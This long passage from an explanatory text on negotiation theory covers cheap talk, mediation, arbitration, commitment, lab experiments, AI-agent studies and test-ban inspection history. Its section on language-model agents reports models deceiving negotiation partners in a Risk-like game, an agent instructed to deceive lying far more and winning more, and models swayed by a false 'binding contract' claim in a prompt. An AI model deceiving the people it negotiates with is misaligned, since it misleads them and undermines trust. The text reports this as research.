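If B learned nothing from a refusal, B would hold out, and both kinds of A would prefer the coin toss. But if B takes a refusal as a sign of patience, B gives in. A patient A then gains by refusing and a hurried A does not, so B's conclusion is correct. Peter Cramton and Thomas Palfrey drew attention to this problem in *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (1995). They argued that parties deciding whether to accept a procedure will consider what the others would infer from a refusal, so comparing the procedure with the outcome expected under the original beliefs isn't enough.

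B could prevent the refusal by offering A a ¾ chance of winning the draw. This is worth 9 to A, so a patient A would have no reason to refuse, and B would get 7 on average. But B does slightly better by offering the fair toss and letting a patient A refuse it. B then has a 70% chance of getting 8 and a 30% chance of getting 5, or 7.1 on average.

In this example, a procedure that everyone accepts could produce the same result if it included the option of A's standard after a year's delay. Gorkem Celik and Michael Peters showed in *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism* (2011) that this isn't always possible. Some outcomes can occur only if certain parties refuse the procedure, because their refusal changes what both sides believe when they go on without it.

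B's inference is reliable only if a hurried A has no other reason to refuse. If many companies turned down tosses because their lawyers disliked gambling, a refusal might not raise B's estimate above 57%. B would then hold out, and a patient A would do better to accept the toss.

### Whether expected arbitration discourages concessions

A procedure can affect the negotiations that come before it. In the simplest version of the dispute over standards, giving in is worth 6, a toss is worth 8 on average, and each month of waiting subtracts 1. If the companies know that a toss is coming, neither will give in during the last two months before it, because waiting for the toss is worth more than 6. A toss scheduled two months ahead therefore leaves each with 6 on average, the same as the war of attrition, and they gain the full benefit only if they toss at once. Similarly, Farrell and Simcoe find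 that when quality differs, announcing the toss for later than the best time merely slows concessions.

Arbitration can discourage concessions if the arbitrator tends to split the difference. Suppose A wants more inspections and B fewer, and both would accept any number from four to eight. If A's last offer was eight and B's was four, the arbitrator awards six. If A had come down to seven, the award would have been 5.5. Each inspection a side concedes moves the award half an inspection in the other side's favor, so both may stay at their opening positions.

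The parties may still settle, since both can predict the award. If they expect six inspections and arbitration costs each side as much as half an inspection, A will accept 5.5 or more and B will accept 6.5 or less, so agreeing on six saves both the expense. But they may not settle if both are optimistic. If A expects an award of 6.6 and B expects 5.4, A will accept no less than 6.1 and B no more than 5.9, so they go to arbitration. They would settle if arbitration cost each side as much as a whole inspection. Making arbitration cheaper therefore makes it easier to use, but also gives the parties less reason to avoid it by settling.

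In 1966, the economist Carl Stevens suggested a different remedy, now known as final-offer arbitration. The arbitrator must choose one side's last offer without changing it, so an extreme offer is likely to lose. Suppose the arbitrator picks the offer closer to his view, and the parties think this view is equally likely to be anywhere from five to seven inspections. In equilibrium, A asks for seven and B offers five. If A asked for eight, it would win only a quarter of the time and get an average of 5.75 inspections instead of 6.

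The offers are closer than eight and four, but they still don't meet, because each side accepts a lower chance of winning in exchange for a better result if it wins. The gap shrinks as the arbitrator becomes more predictable. An arbitrator who must choose between two offers also cannot impose the kind of rule that made a developer reveal how much testing its system needed. Parties who want both the information and the concessions could let the arbitrator decide freely but hide their earlier offers from him, so that a concession in failed talks doesn't count against the side that made it.

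## Laboratory experiments with people

The models of talk, mediation and arbitration assume that people work out what others will do and respond to it. Economists test this by having people, usually students, play the games for money. Each participant typically plays a round with an anonymous partner, then switches to another. The experimenters set the payoffs, so they know each participant's bias and private information, which nobody can observe directly in a real negotiation.

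### Senders who reveal more than they should

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested the basic model of cheap talk with 92 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles. A sender sees a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and reports it to a receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then chooses a whole number from 1 to 9 and earns most by matching the secret number. The sender wants the receiver's choice to exceed the secret number by a certain amount, called the bias, which both players know.

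In the most informative equilibrium, a sender with a bias of 0.5 is completely honest. With a bias of 1.2, the sender reveals only whether the number is at most 3, and with a bias of 2, only whether it is 1. With a bias of 4, the sender's message should convey nothing about the number. The table compares these predictions with the results. A correlation of 1 means that two numbers move together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

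| Bias | Secret number and message: predicted, actual | Message and choice: predicted, actual | Receiver's payoff: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 110, 102 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 95, 94 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 87, 84 |
| 4 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 72, 66 |

As the theory predicts, senders in Cai and Wang's experiment revealed less and receivers trusted them less as the gap between their interests (the bias) grew. But except at the smallest bias, senders revealed more and receivers relied on them more than the theory allows. Cai and Wang call this overcommunication.

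The extra information did not help the receivers. With a bias of 4, they earned an average of 66 points, but would have earned 72 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders earned 37 instead of the predicted 29. The messages did contain useful information. When a sender said "5", the secret number averaged 3.25 and was 1 in 44% of cases. A receiver who heard "5" could expect about 80 points from choosing 3, compared with about 70 from taking the message literally. A regulator in this position would benefit from a developer's claims only if it knew how much developers usually exaggerate.

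To explain the results, Cai and Wang sorted participants by how many steps ahead they seemed to think. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed the message. More sophisticated senders named the number they wanted the receiver to choose, and more sophisticated receivers subtracted the bias from the message. About 75% of the participants fitted one of these types or an even more sophisticated one.

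A receiver does badly by subtracting the sender's bias from an honest message or by trusting a dishonest one. With random pairing, these mismatches partly cancelled the gains from extra honesty, so average payoffs stayed close to the predictions. Those payoffs are therefore weak evidence that people played the equilibrium. People also showed no clear sign of learning to play it over a session of 31 rounds.

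Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication in Taiwan. Behaviour was closer to equilibrium in a game with three numbers than in a harder one with five, so some of the excess honesty may come from the difficulty of the game.

People might also tell the truth because they dislike lying. *Preferences vs. strategic thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) separated this motive from strategic thinking by having teams decide in both strategic and non-strategic settings. In the strategic setting, the vast majority of truthful behaviour was also the senders' best response given their beliefs. It is therefore risky to count on the same honesty from a company that expects to gain by lying.

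Later experiments have confirmed the effect of bias but not the predicted form of the equilibrium. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, which reviews 25 years of evidence, reports little or no support for the prediction that senders divide the possible states into intervals. Senders instead seem to add something to the true number, so receivers can infer more than the theory predicts.

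### Whether a promise to cooperate is worth anything

Aumann argued that a promise to cooperate conveys nothing if the speaker wants the listener to cooperate regardless of what the speaker plans to do. Two experiments on this claim produced different results.

Charness recruited 252 people in Barcelona. In the main treatment, one member of each pair marked an intended move on a slip of paper, the other read it, and then both chose their moves. With payoffs ten times those of the two companies in Aumann's game, both players cooperated in 86% of pairs, compared with 17% when nobody could send a message. Results were almost the same in two other versions, in which a player lost less by cooperating alone.

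In the version with the companies' payoffs, senders kept 89% of their promises to cooperate. Receivers do better by trusting a promise than by playing safe only if senders keep more than 87.5% of their promises, so trusting gained them very little. Senders had a stronger reason to keep their promises, because 96% of receivers cooperated after hearing one.

Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to check whether people simply felt bound by what they had written. In 79% of cases senders promised to cooperate, but they kept only about one promise in ten, and receivers rarely believed them. A written promise was therefore not enough to secure cooperation when a player earned more by defecting, whatever the other player did.

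Clark and colleagues tested 160 people in Manchester. In each game, two players announced their intentions at the same time and then chose whether to cooperate. In both games, each player gets 1,000 if both cooperate, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. In Aumann's game, a player who doesn't cooperate gets 900 if the other does and 700 otherwise, and so has a reason to lie. In a comparison game, that player gets 800 either way and has no such reason. The average payoffs in the table are calculated from these numbers and the observed frequencies.

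| | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison game, no talk | 2% | 30% | 684 |
| Comparison game, talk | 70% | 13.5% | 886 |
| Aumann's game, no talk | 5.5% | 27% | 649 |
| Aumann's game, talk | 18.5% | 47% | 638 |

People behaved much the same in both games when they could not talk. When they could, they made similar announcements in both. But after both players had announced cooperation, more than 96% of choices were cooperative in the comparison game, compared with fewer than half in Aumann's game. Talk encouraged some players to cooperate in Aumann's game, but many of their partners did not, so average payoffs did not rise. Clark and colleagues ran each treatment in 1994 and again in 1996, with similar results.

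The two studies of Aumann's game used the same threshold of ⅞, so the risk of trusting a partner doesn't explain why they disagree. One difference is that Charness let only one player speak. For that to explain the disagreement, one-way announcements would have to work better than two-way announcements in Aumann's game. In an earlier experiment that both papers discuss, Cooper and colleagues found the opposite in the comparison game, where two-way announcements produced mutual cooperation 90% of the time and one-way announcements only 53%.

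Charness's participants also cooperated more often without any talk (29% of choices, compared with 19% in Manchester). The organizers re-paired them within hidden groups of six, so good experiences could spread through a group, while Clark and colleagues never paired the same two people twice. Any of these differences may have mattered, and neither study shows which did.

When Charness required senders to choose their move before writing the message, behaviour was less predictable and closer to Aumann's view. Farrell had expected this, because a player who has already decided to cheat can only use the message to mislead. By this reasoning, a company's promise to test is more credible if the company makes it before fixing its release schedule.

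### Talk before bargaining, and promises with penalties

Talk can also help when a buyer and a seller each know only what a deal is worth to themselves. Kathleen Valley and co-authors (2002) studied the bargaining game in which both sides name a price and trade if the prices are compatible. Pairs who could talk beforehand completed more of the worthwhile deals than any equilibrium allows, especially if they talked face to face. They did so largely by agreeing on a single price that both then named. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes that each side shades its price whenever that pays. People who have just agreed on a price apparently do this less, so the result is consistent with the theorem.

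Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992) compared promises with penalties in groups that shared a resource, such as a fishery, that each member was tempted to overuse. Groups that could talk repeatedly earned considerably more, although nothing enforced their agreements. Penalties without talk did little good, because the fines and the fees for imposing them used up much of the gain. When the temptation was large, groups did best if they talked once and then chose their own system of penalties. As in the model of Han and colleagues, agreed penalties made promises more effective. But promises also helped without penalties, whereas in that model they have no effect on their own.

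A party's record may be more persuasive than its words. Feltovich reports a trust game experiment in which an investor decided whether to hand over money and an allocator decided how much to return. In some treatments the investor received a message from the allocator, saw the allocator's previous decision, or both. Cooperation rose substantially when investors could see the previous decision, but messages had little effect. In theory neither should have mattered, because an allocator interested only in money would keep everything.

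### Whether people understand commitment

Unlike people who only make promises, senders in an experiment reported by Frechette (2017) could bind themselves to a rule for disclosing information, as a developer does by committing to run a test and publish the result. The sender always wants the receiver to take a favourable action, but the receiver wants to take it only when the facts justify it. After choosing a rule, the sender learns the facts and may secretly revise the rule, but the revision doesn't always take effect. Commitment is stronger when the original rule applies more often.

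In theory, commitment should make messages more informative when senders can lie and less informative when they can only conceal. Without commitment, nobody would believe a sender who can lie. When senders can only conceal, receivers already infer bad news from silence, and commitment lets senders group some bad cases with good ones, as in the test that unsafe systems sometimes pass. Both predictions were correct in the laboratory. Senders also revealed more when receivers demanded stronger evidence, as a developer does when the regulator raises its standard.

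Theory was less accurate about how much senders would reveal. Senders who could only conceal information revealed more than predicted, and those who could lie revealed less. Still, participants learned both to exploit commitment and to respond to it. This gives some indirect support to the inspection models, in which an announced plan deters cheating only if the other side understands that the plan is binding.

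### A mediator who brought honesty but not peace

Casella and colleagues tested the mediator proposed by Hörner and colleagues with 144 participants at Columbia University. Two players divide 100 points, and each player is either strong or weak, which only that player knows. If they fail to agree, 30 points are lost. A strong player facing a weak one then gets the remaining 70, while two players of the same type get 35 each.

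Everyone played with direct talk, with a computer as mediator and with another participant as mediator. The experimenters displayed the computer's rule to all of them. In sessions where each player had a 50% chance of being strong, the rule was:

- If both players say they are weak, propose 50 points each.
- If only one says it is strong, propose 70 points for that player with probability ⅝ and otherwise an equal split.
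- If both say they are strong, propose an equal split half the time and otherwise withdraw, which leads to conflict.

If everyone told the truth and accepted every proposal, this rule would produce peace 87.5% of the time. In other sessions, the chance of being strong was one third, and a different rule could produce peace 78% of the time.

| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
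| Weak players who admit it, 50% chance of strength | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| Peace, 50% chance of strength | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| Weak players who admit it, one-third chance of strength | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| Peace, one-third chance of strength | 49% | 40% | 46% |

The computer mediator made weak players much more honest, as predicted, but it did not make peace more common. This is more surprising because direct talk in this experiment lacked the public lottery that makes it most effective in theory, which should have made mediation's advantage even larger.

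Mediation failed partly because the best rule gives players almost no reason to follow it. When each player has a 50% chance of being strong, a weak player expects 43.75 points whether they tell the truth or claim to be strong, as long as everyone else behaves as intended. A strong player offered an equal split doesn't know the opponent's type and expects 50 points whether they accept or fight.

A small amount of lying upsets this balance. If 10% of weak players claimed to be strong, a strong player's opponent would be slightly more likely to be weak, and fighting would be worth about 50.3 points. A strong player who cared only about points would then reject the equal split. If all strong players rejected it, peace would fall from 87.5% to about 56%, even if everyone told the truth. Casella and colleagues prove that a sudden drop like this occurs whenever the best mediator has to conceal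 the opponent's type.

In the experiment, strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of the equal splits. The theory predicts more rejections when so many players lie, but some strong players may have disliked the risk of fighting. Weak players who lied did further damage, because the computer withdrew from many disputes in which both players claimed to be strong.

Concealment cannot be the whole explanation. When the chance of strength was one third, the best mediator had nothing to conceal, and a little lying should have reduced peace only a little. Yet peace was no more common than with direct talk. The computer withdrew 228 times, but would have withdrawn only 107 times if all weak players had been honest. About two thirds of weak players lost no more than 5% of their payoff by departing from their best choice, whereas only 10–20% would have done so well by playing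 at random. A mechanism is likely to fail if it works only when people avoid mistakes that barely affect them.

For the sessions with a 50% chance of strength, Casella and colleagues calculate that a mediator who concealed nothing could still achieve 80% peace in theory, giving up 7.5 percentage points to avoid the sudden drop. The results from the sessions with a one-third chance of strength suggest that real players might fall well short of 80%.

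Human mediators did worst. They earned 60 points if both players accepted their proposal, 40 if they withdrew and 20 if a player rejected it. They were untrained, had no chance to build a reputation and could not commit to walking away, so their results have little bearing on experienced diplomats. The experiment also does not rule out mediation in other disputes. Casella and colleagues cite Blume and co-authors (2019), who studied a game in which only one side had private information. Mediation in that game made people more truthful and improved payoffs moderately, though by less than theory predicts.

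### Votes and arbitrators

A party may vote "no" as a bargaining tactic. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, model this with one proposer and two responders, each of whom privately knows how good the status quo is for them. The proposer has two chances to pass a reform, but the talks may end immediately if the first proposal fails.

Suppose the reform creates 100 to divide, and the status quo is worth 10 to a responder who is keen on reform and 30 to one who is reluctant. Suppose also that the proposer has come to believe the first responder is reluctant and the second is keen. If both must agree, the final proposal gives the first responder 30 and the second 10. If one responder's vote is enough, the proposer gives the second responder 10 and the first nothing. Looking reluctant therefore helps a responder under unanimity but hurts under majority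 rule, because the proposer can then do without the reluctant party.

Under unanimity, responders therefore have a reason to reject an early offer that they would otherwise accept, so the proposer must offer more to win their votes. Over a wide range of values, a proposer who needs only one vote makes an offer that secures it at once, while one who needs both makes an offer that may be rejected. The model leads to the same conclusion as Miettinen and Vanberg's, but through private information rather than public commitments. The result is theoretical, with no experiment to support it. The nearest test is the one by Kwiek and colleagues, whose committees lost more by waiting each other out than they gained from better decisions.

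Orley Ashenfelter, Janet Currie, Henry Farber and Matthew Spiegel (1992) tested arbitration more directly. They had pairs bargain over money under several systems of arbitration, drawing the arbitrator's preferred award from the same distribution in each. Pairs failed to agree much less often when there was no arbitrator and they got nothing if they failed. This supports the worry that arbitration discourages settlement, but it doesn't show that parties are better off without an arbitrator, since each failure then costs them far more.

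Final-offer arbitration led to at least as many disputes as ordinary arbitration, even though it is meant to bring the parties closer together. Disputes were rarer when an ordinary arbitrator's award was harder to predict, which suggests that people settle partly to avoid risk. A government that wants negotiators to settle might therefore prefer a less predictable arbitrator, although the losing side may find it harder to accept the award.

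### From students to states and firms

Participants earned an average of about $10 in Barcelona, £8.20 in Manchester and $28 at Columbia. Governments at risk of war will think harder than students playing for these sums, so careless mistakes should matter less. But higher stakes would not fix the problem with the mediator's rule. Even if every payoff were a thousand times larger, a weak party would still do as well by lying as by telling the truth, and a strong party would still do as well by fighting as by settling. Whether real parties would follow the rule depends on how they behave when they are nearly indifferent, and the experiment may be a fair guide to that.

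Other features of the laboratory make promises look less reliable than they may be between firms. Anonymous players who meet once cannot punish a broken promise or protect a reputation, whereas companies and states deal with each other for years. Feltovich's results suggest that repeated dealings matter, provided that the other side can see what a party did last time. When a company skips tests in secret, its rival doesn't know, so their situation is closer to that of the anonymous players.

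Unlike real negotiators, the receivers in Cai and Wang's experiment knew exactly how much the sender wanted to mislead them. Even so, with a bias of 4 they did worse than if they had ignored the messages. A regulator has to guess a developer's bias, so it could easily make larger errors. But it employs specialists who have read many such claims, while the students had at most 31 rounds of practice.

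The samples are also smaller than they appear. Casella and colleagues observed 4,320 pairings, but these came from only 12 sessions, and participants within each session influenced one another. The data are enough to reject the predicted peace rate of 87.5%, but not to exclude a modest benefit or harm from the computer mediator. Effect sizes also poorly predict behaviour elsewhere, as the results from Barcelona and Manchester show for almost the same game. The finding that bias reduces the information in talk has better support, because researchers have replicated it for decades with different participants and versions of the game.

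## Experiments with software agents

Students in the Barcelona experiment had no way to bind themselves, and they kept only about one in ten of the promises they made in a prisoner's dilemma. Software agents can sometimes bind themselves, either because a rival can read their code before the game starts or because both agents run on a platform that carries out their contract even if one later tries to withdraw.

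### Promises that depend on the other side's promise

Ludovic Renou (2009) studied commitment games, in which each party first makes a binding commitment to rule out some of its own actions and then acts. This would help the two cautious companies from the first example. Once A has visibly ruled out skipping the tests, B gets 3 by testing and only 2 by skipping. But Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, point out that no commitment of this kind leads to mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. If B can get 4 by skipping, it will skip, and A will get 0 if it has bound itself to test.

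Adam Kalai and co-authors (2010) let each player's commitment depend on the other's. Suppose A adopts this rule, and B can read it: "Test if the other company has adopted this same rule. Otherwise, skip." The table shows A's payoffs in the original prisoner's dilemma.

| | B adopts the rule | B always skips | B always tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A adopts the rule | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| A always skips | 1 | 1 | 4 |
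| A always tests | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If both adopt the rule, both test, and neither can gain by switching. Adopting it is also safe, because A never gets less than it would by always skipping. A doesn't need to trust B, only whatever carries out the rule. But both companies skipping is still an equilibrium, so they could fail to use the rule even when it is available.

The rule must be worded to avoid circularity. If each company says, "I will test if your rule makes you test," neither rule can be resolved without first resolving the other. A program can avoid this by checking whether the rival's code is identical to its own, but then a stray space in one program would make both companies skip testing. Kalai and co-authors avoid the circularity by giving the parties a fixed set of commitments to choose from.

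They prove that in two-party games, conditional commitments can support practically any outcome that gives each party at least what it can secure by itself, including very unequal ones. For example, A could offer a rule under which B always tests and A skips just under two thirds of the time. On average, A would get almost 3.67 and B slightly more than 1, so B would do better to accept than to let both skip. The companies would then have to bargain over which rule to adopt. If they committed to incompatible rules, they could both end up skipping, like Schelling's bargainers whose letters crossed.

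### Revealing a secret on condition

Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton (2023) extended conditional commitments to private information. In their model, a party can commit to truthfully reveal what it knows if the other side's commitment meets certain conditions. They show when this allows the parties to reach an efficient outcome without a mediator.

The condition can matter a great deal when revealing a secret is dangerous. In the arms-control example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement was impossible if inspections shifted 1.5 from B to A in a conflict, because A would then demand more than B was willing to give up. Suppose B admits inspectors only if A has handed its decision to a program that cannot attack unless it finds B arming. A could no longer exploit the other secrets that inspections reveal, so A would accept its payoff from a conflict without inspections, which is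 5. B could also get 5. The inspections would still have to detect arming often enough to deter it.

Governments do not make decisions with programs that their rivals can read. Zhu and colleagues think that requiring even software agents to reveal their source code may be impractical. Publishing a language model's code would not help much, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can simply read as a decision rule.

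### Commitments that others can check afterwards

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that require less transparency. Observers only need to be able to tell from the parties' actions whether they kept their word. A court could then punish a breach, or the offender could lose its reputation.

In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Suppose each expects to win by sending its navy, and winning is worth 5. They can't agree on a fixed outcome, because each would want at least 5 and no outcome gives them more than 7 in total. They can instead play a "token game". Each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, they reveal the papers together, and a binding rule sets their real actions based on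 the two words.

| | Both choose announcement | One chooses navy, the other announcement | Both choose navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dispute | 2 each | 5 and 0 | −10 each |
| Token game | 3.2 each | 5 and 2 | −4 each |

If both write "navy", for example, a coin toss decides between a war (−10 each) and joint control (2 each), for an average of −4. Every payoff in the token game is 2 more than 0.6 times the real one. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld's table has −5.5 instead of −4, which doesn't fit their formula.) This change of scale gives neither country a reason to choose differently, so each should write down what it would otherwise have done. Neither country is worse off on average, whatever the result would have been. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this a safe Pareto improvement. It depends on the binding rule, without which the words on the paper would be cheap talk.

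The rule may be hard to enforce when the coin toss requires war. Both countries would rather share the seaway, and they would have more reason to write "navy" if they expected to be able to cancel the war. The mediator between two strong states had the same problem, because he had to be willing to let them fight.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider two other types of commitment. In one, which they call disarmament, parties rule out some of their actions. In the other, parties can credibly reveal how they would have acted and agree on a better outcome for each case. Computers can quickly determine whether a suitable token game with lotteries exists, but nobody knows a fast general method for answering the same question about disarmament.

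### Agents that learn to commit

Zhu and colleagues trained agents by trial and error in games where the environment enforces commitments. Each round has three steps:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. The agents see all the proposals, and each decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
3. If all commit, the environment carries out the plan. Otherwise, each agent chooses freely.

The agents first played a prisoner's dilemma in which each lost 1 if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. An agent that defected alone lost nothing, and its partner lost 3. The agents learned to propose cooperation and to commit to it almost every time. Without a joint commitment, their probability of cooperating fell to zero, so they cooperated only because the commitment was enforced. They also learned to reject the plan if the other agent proposed to defect while they cooperated. Agents trained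 without a commitment device ended up defecting.

In another game, one agent could give up 1 so that the other gained 2. No plan for a single round could benefit both, but agents that could commit to several rounds learned to take turns, and each gained an average of 0.5 per round. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, groups of two to ten agents agreed on a joint plan more than 99% of the time.

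The training method helped by teaching each agent to consider how its proposals would affect the others' decisions and, in the shared-fund game, by penalizing proposals that would leave any agent worse off. The results depend on enforcement that never fails, but not on a particular generation of AI products, because the agents learned from the payoffs of one game at a time and were not language models.

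### A binding contract that exists only in the prompt

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 1,535 stories about risky decisions, such as whether to limit autonomous weapons. GPT-5.1 wrote the stories to fit six simple games. Each model decided separately for each side. The two decisions produced the highest total payoff in 61% of all stories and 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas.

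The researchers then added a few sentences to the stories and tested six of the models again. In one version, the other party had sent a private message that it intended to cooperate. In another, the other party had signed a binding contract to do so, with monitoring and large penalties. Neither version placed an obligation on the model, and the contract existed only in the story.

If a model believes either statement, the effect should in theory depend on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, it should still defect. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst result for both, so a driver who knows that the other will swerve should go straight.

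Both models went straight in 6% of the original Chicken stories, 26% of those with the message and 38% of those with the contract. Across all six games, the contract raised the share of best outcomes by only 3 percentage points, the smallest improvement from any of the five additions the researchers tried.

The crashes happened because each side read that the other would swerve. Real contracts binding both sides would have made both swerve, and a contract binding only one would have let the other go straight without a crash. The experiment therefore measures how models react to a false claim of a "binding contract" and provides little evidence about the effects of real ones. It also suggests that a rival could influence these models just by claiming to have signed a contract. The higher crash rate with the contract fits the idea that the models found it more convincing than a message.

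The most effective addition was a sentence saying that a respected mediator recommended cooperation, which raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. The models may have just followed advice, because the mediator told them what to do, while the contract only described what the other side would do. The result therefore doesn't show that mediation works better than contracts. The mediator in theoretical work has a harder task, since he has to persuade parties who can work out what he is hiding.

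In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language model agents negotiate their own enforceable contracts. The agents bargain while moving towards goals in a game where cooperating often means a loss at first and a gain only later. Some contracts are converted into computer code, while others stay in ordinary language. The researchers tested models of different sizes from several providers and found that contracts could produce better cooperative outcomes than ordinary trading. Newer models may negotiate better or worse contracts, but they are bound by the terms of a contract in code either way. The effect of a contract in ordinary language also depends on how someone interprets it. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation between AI agents, suggests disarmament as a natural next mechanism to test.

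### Talk without enforcement

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) examines non-binding messages. Pairs of agents play one of four games for ten rounds without knowing when the game will end. In each round, both agents write a message before seeing the other's, then choose an action. The researchers ran 100 pairs for each combination of model, game, story and type of communication. All four games use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in different arrangements, so differences in behavior between games come from the incentives rather than the size of the payoffs. The stabilizing effect in the title does not necessarily mean more cooperation, since steady defection is also stable.

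One of the four games is a stag hunt in which an agent gets 5 if both cooperate. If it plays safe, it gets 3 when the other cooperates and 1 otherwise. As in Aumann's game, an agent does better when the other cooperates, whatever it does itself. But cooperating is worthwhile here if the other is at least one third likely to cooperate, while in Aumann's game the threshold is seven eighths. This stag hunt is therefore a weaker test of whether talk can build trust.

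*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) compares messages in ordinary language with numerical messages. In games played once, communication had less effect in a prisoner's dilemma than in a stag hunt, as theory predicts. But even in the prisoner's dilemma, ordinary language sometimes increased cooperation between two agents with selfish personalities, while numerical messages did not. When one agent was cooperative and the other selfish, ordinary language could reduce cooperation, in one stag hunt case to 27%. The effects varied from model to model, so a newer model may not respond to messages in the same way.

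O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, studied longer relationships in a game of conquest modelled on Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories, and each has a secret goal. They can make deals in private conversations, for example to share information or not to attack each other, but nothing enforces the deals. The six models were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash Lite, two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 Mini. Forty people also played against them, in 82 games.

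| | Agreements kept | Negotiations with a deceptive message |
|---|---|---|
| Average model | 70% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 31% |
| Humans | 65% | not measured |

The researchers identified deception from the models' private reasoning and had no such record for humans. Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived its partners more often than the average model but also kept more of its agreements. A player can do both by honouring a truce while lying about its goal. Humans and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed reliably in how often they kept agreements, but the difference between humans and the average model was too small to be reliable.

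An agent that could not negotiate won 12% of its games, down from 22%. The other players could still make deals, and only one player could win, so this shows that being excluded is harmful but not that talk benefits the group. An agent told to deceive others when necessary sent deceptive messages in 83% of its negotiations, up from 21%. It kept 62% of its agreements, down from 71%, and won 33% of its games, up from 22%.

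Deception was an advantage against trusting opponents. The average model closed a deal in 94% of its negotiations, and the other players weren't told to be suspicious. The advantage will probably shrink if newer models are harder to deceive. The finding that a short instruction can make an agent much less honest is more worrying for anyone negotiating with one, because they usually can't see its instructions.

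### How much depends on the model

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative. Among small OpenAI models, the rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% to 57%. Affonso ran each of the nine frontier models only once against each fixed strategy in each game, so their individual rates are less certain than these large differences.

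Rankings also depend on the test. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated much more than GPT-5 Nano in Affonso's games (56% compared with 1.5%). But in Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, both sides cooperated in only 9% of stories with Gemini 3 Pro and in 49% with GPT-5 Nano. Most of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, and Gemini 3 Pro often cooperated for nine but always defected in the last. A game played once resembles that last round because no rounds follow it. GPT-5 Nano seems to have responded to the stories, because its joint cooperation fell to zero when Cobben and colleagues showed it only the payoffs. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 98% to zero in the same comparison.

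Cobben and colleagues found signs that a model recognised the test in only 0.34% of the reasoning they sampled, but a model's reasoning may not show everything that affects its behaviour. Two of the 15 models were no longer available when the researchers wanted to repeat part of the study. A company that lets a language model negotiate for it would therefore need to test each new version, using the wording and number of rounds it expects in practice.

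## The record of arms-control negotiations over inspection

Governments have bargained over weapons inspections since the 1950s, and declassified papers now show some of what they said in private.

### Three inspections or eight

Between 1958 and 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground explosions were the main difficulty, because distant instruments could mistake them for small earthquakes, so the Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, describes how the Soviet Union at first demanded what amounted to a veto over each visit. In May 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev suggested fixing a yearly number of visits in advance, so that nobody would have to vote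 on them. He didn't give a number, saying only that it need not be large.

The two sides spent the next four years disagreeing about the figure:

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 a year | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | none, by the end of the year |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 (privately 5) | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | still wanted inspections | none |

The figure of 20 came from an American proposal to inspect a fifth of all unidentified tremors above a certain size, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If ten of the 100 were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test site, three inspections would have a 27% chance of catching at least one test, five would have 42%, eight 58% and 20 90%. If only 40 tremors were ambiguous, and ten were still tests, three inspections would do about as well (59%) as eight among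 100. The number of inspections needed therefore depended heavily on how many Soviet earthquakes looked like explosions.

In January 1959, the American government unknowingly gave the Soviet Union wrong information. It announced that many more earthquakes than expected resembled underground tests, but the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The Air Force's work was so secret that a review did not find the error for several years. The Soviet delegation called the announcement a diversion, and the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had expected it to look like a breach of faith. The Soviet side could not tell an honest mistake from a pretext, because a government that simply wanted more inspectors would have made the same announcement.

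Soviet statements were also hard to interpret. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, reported in 1959 that Soviet scientists privately accepted that a large cavity could muffle an explosion but denied it in the public sessions.

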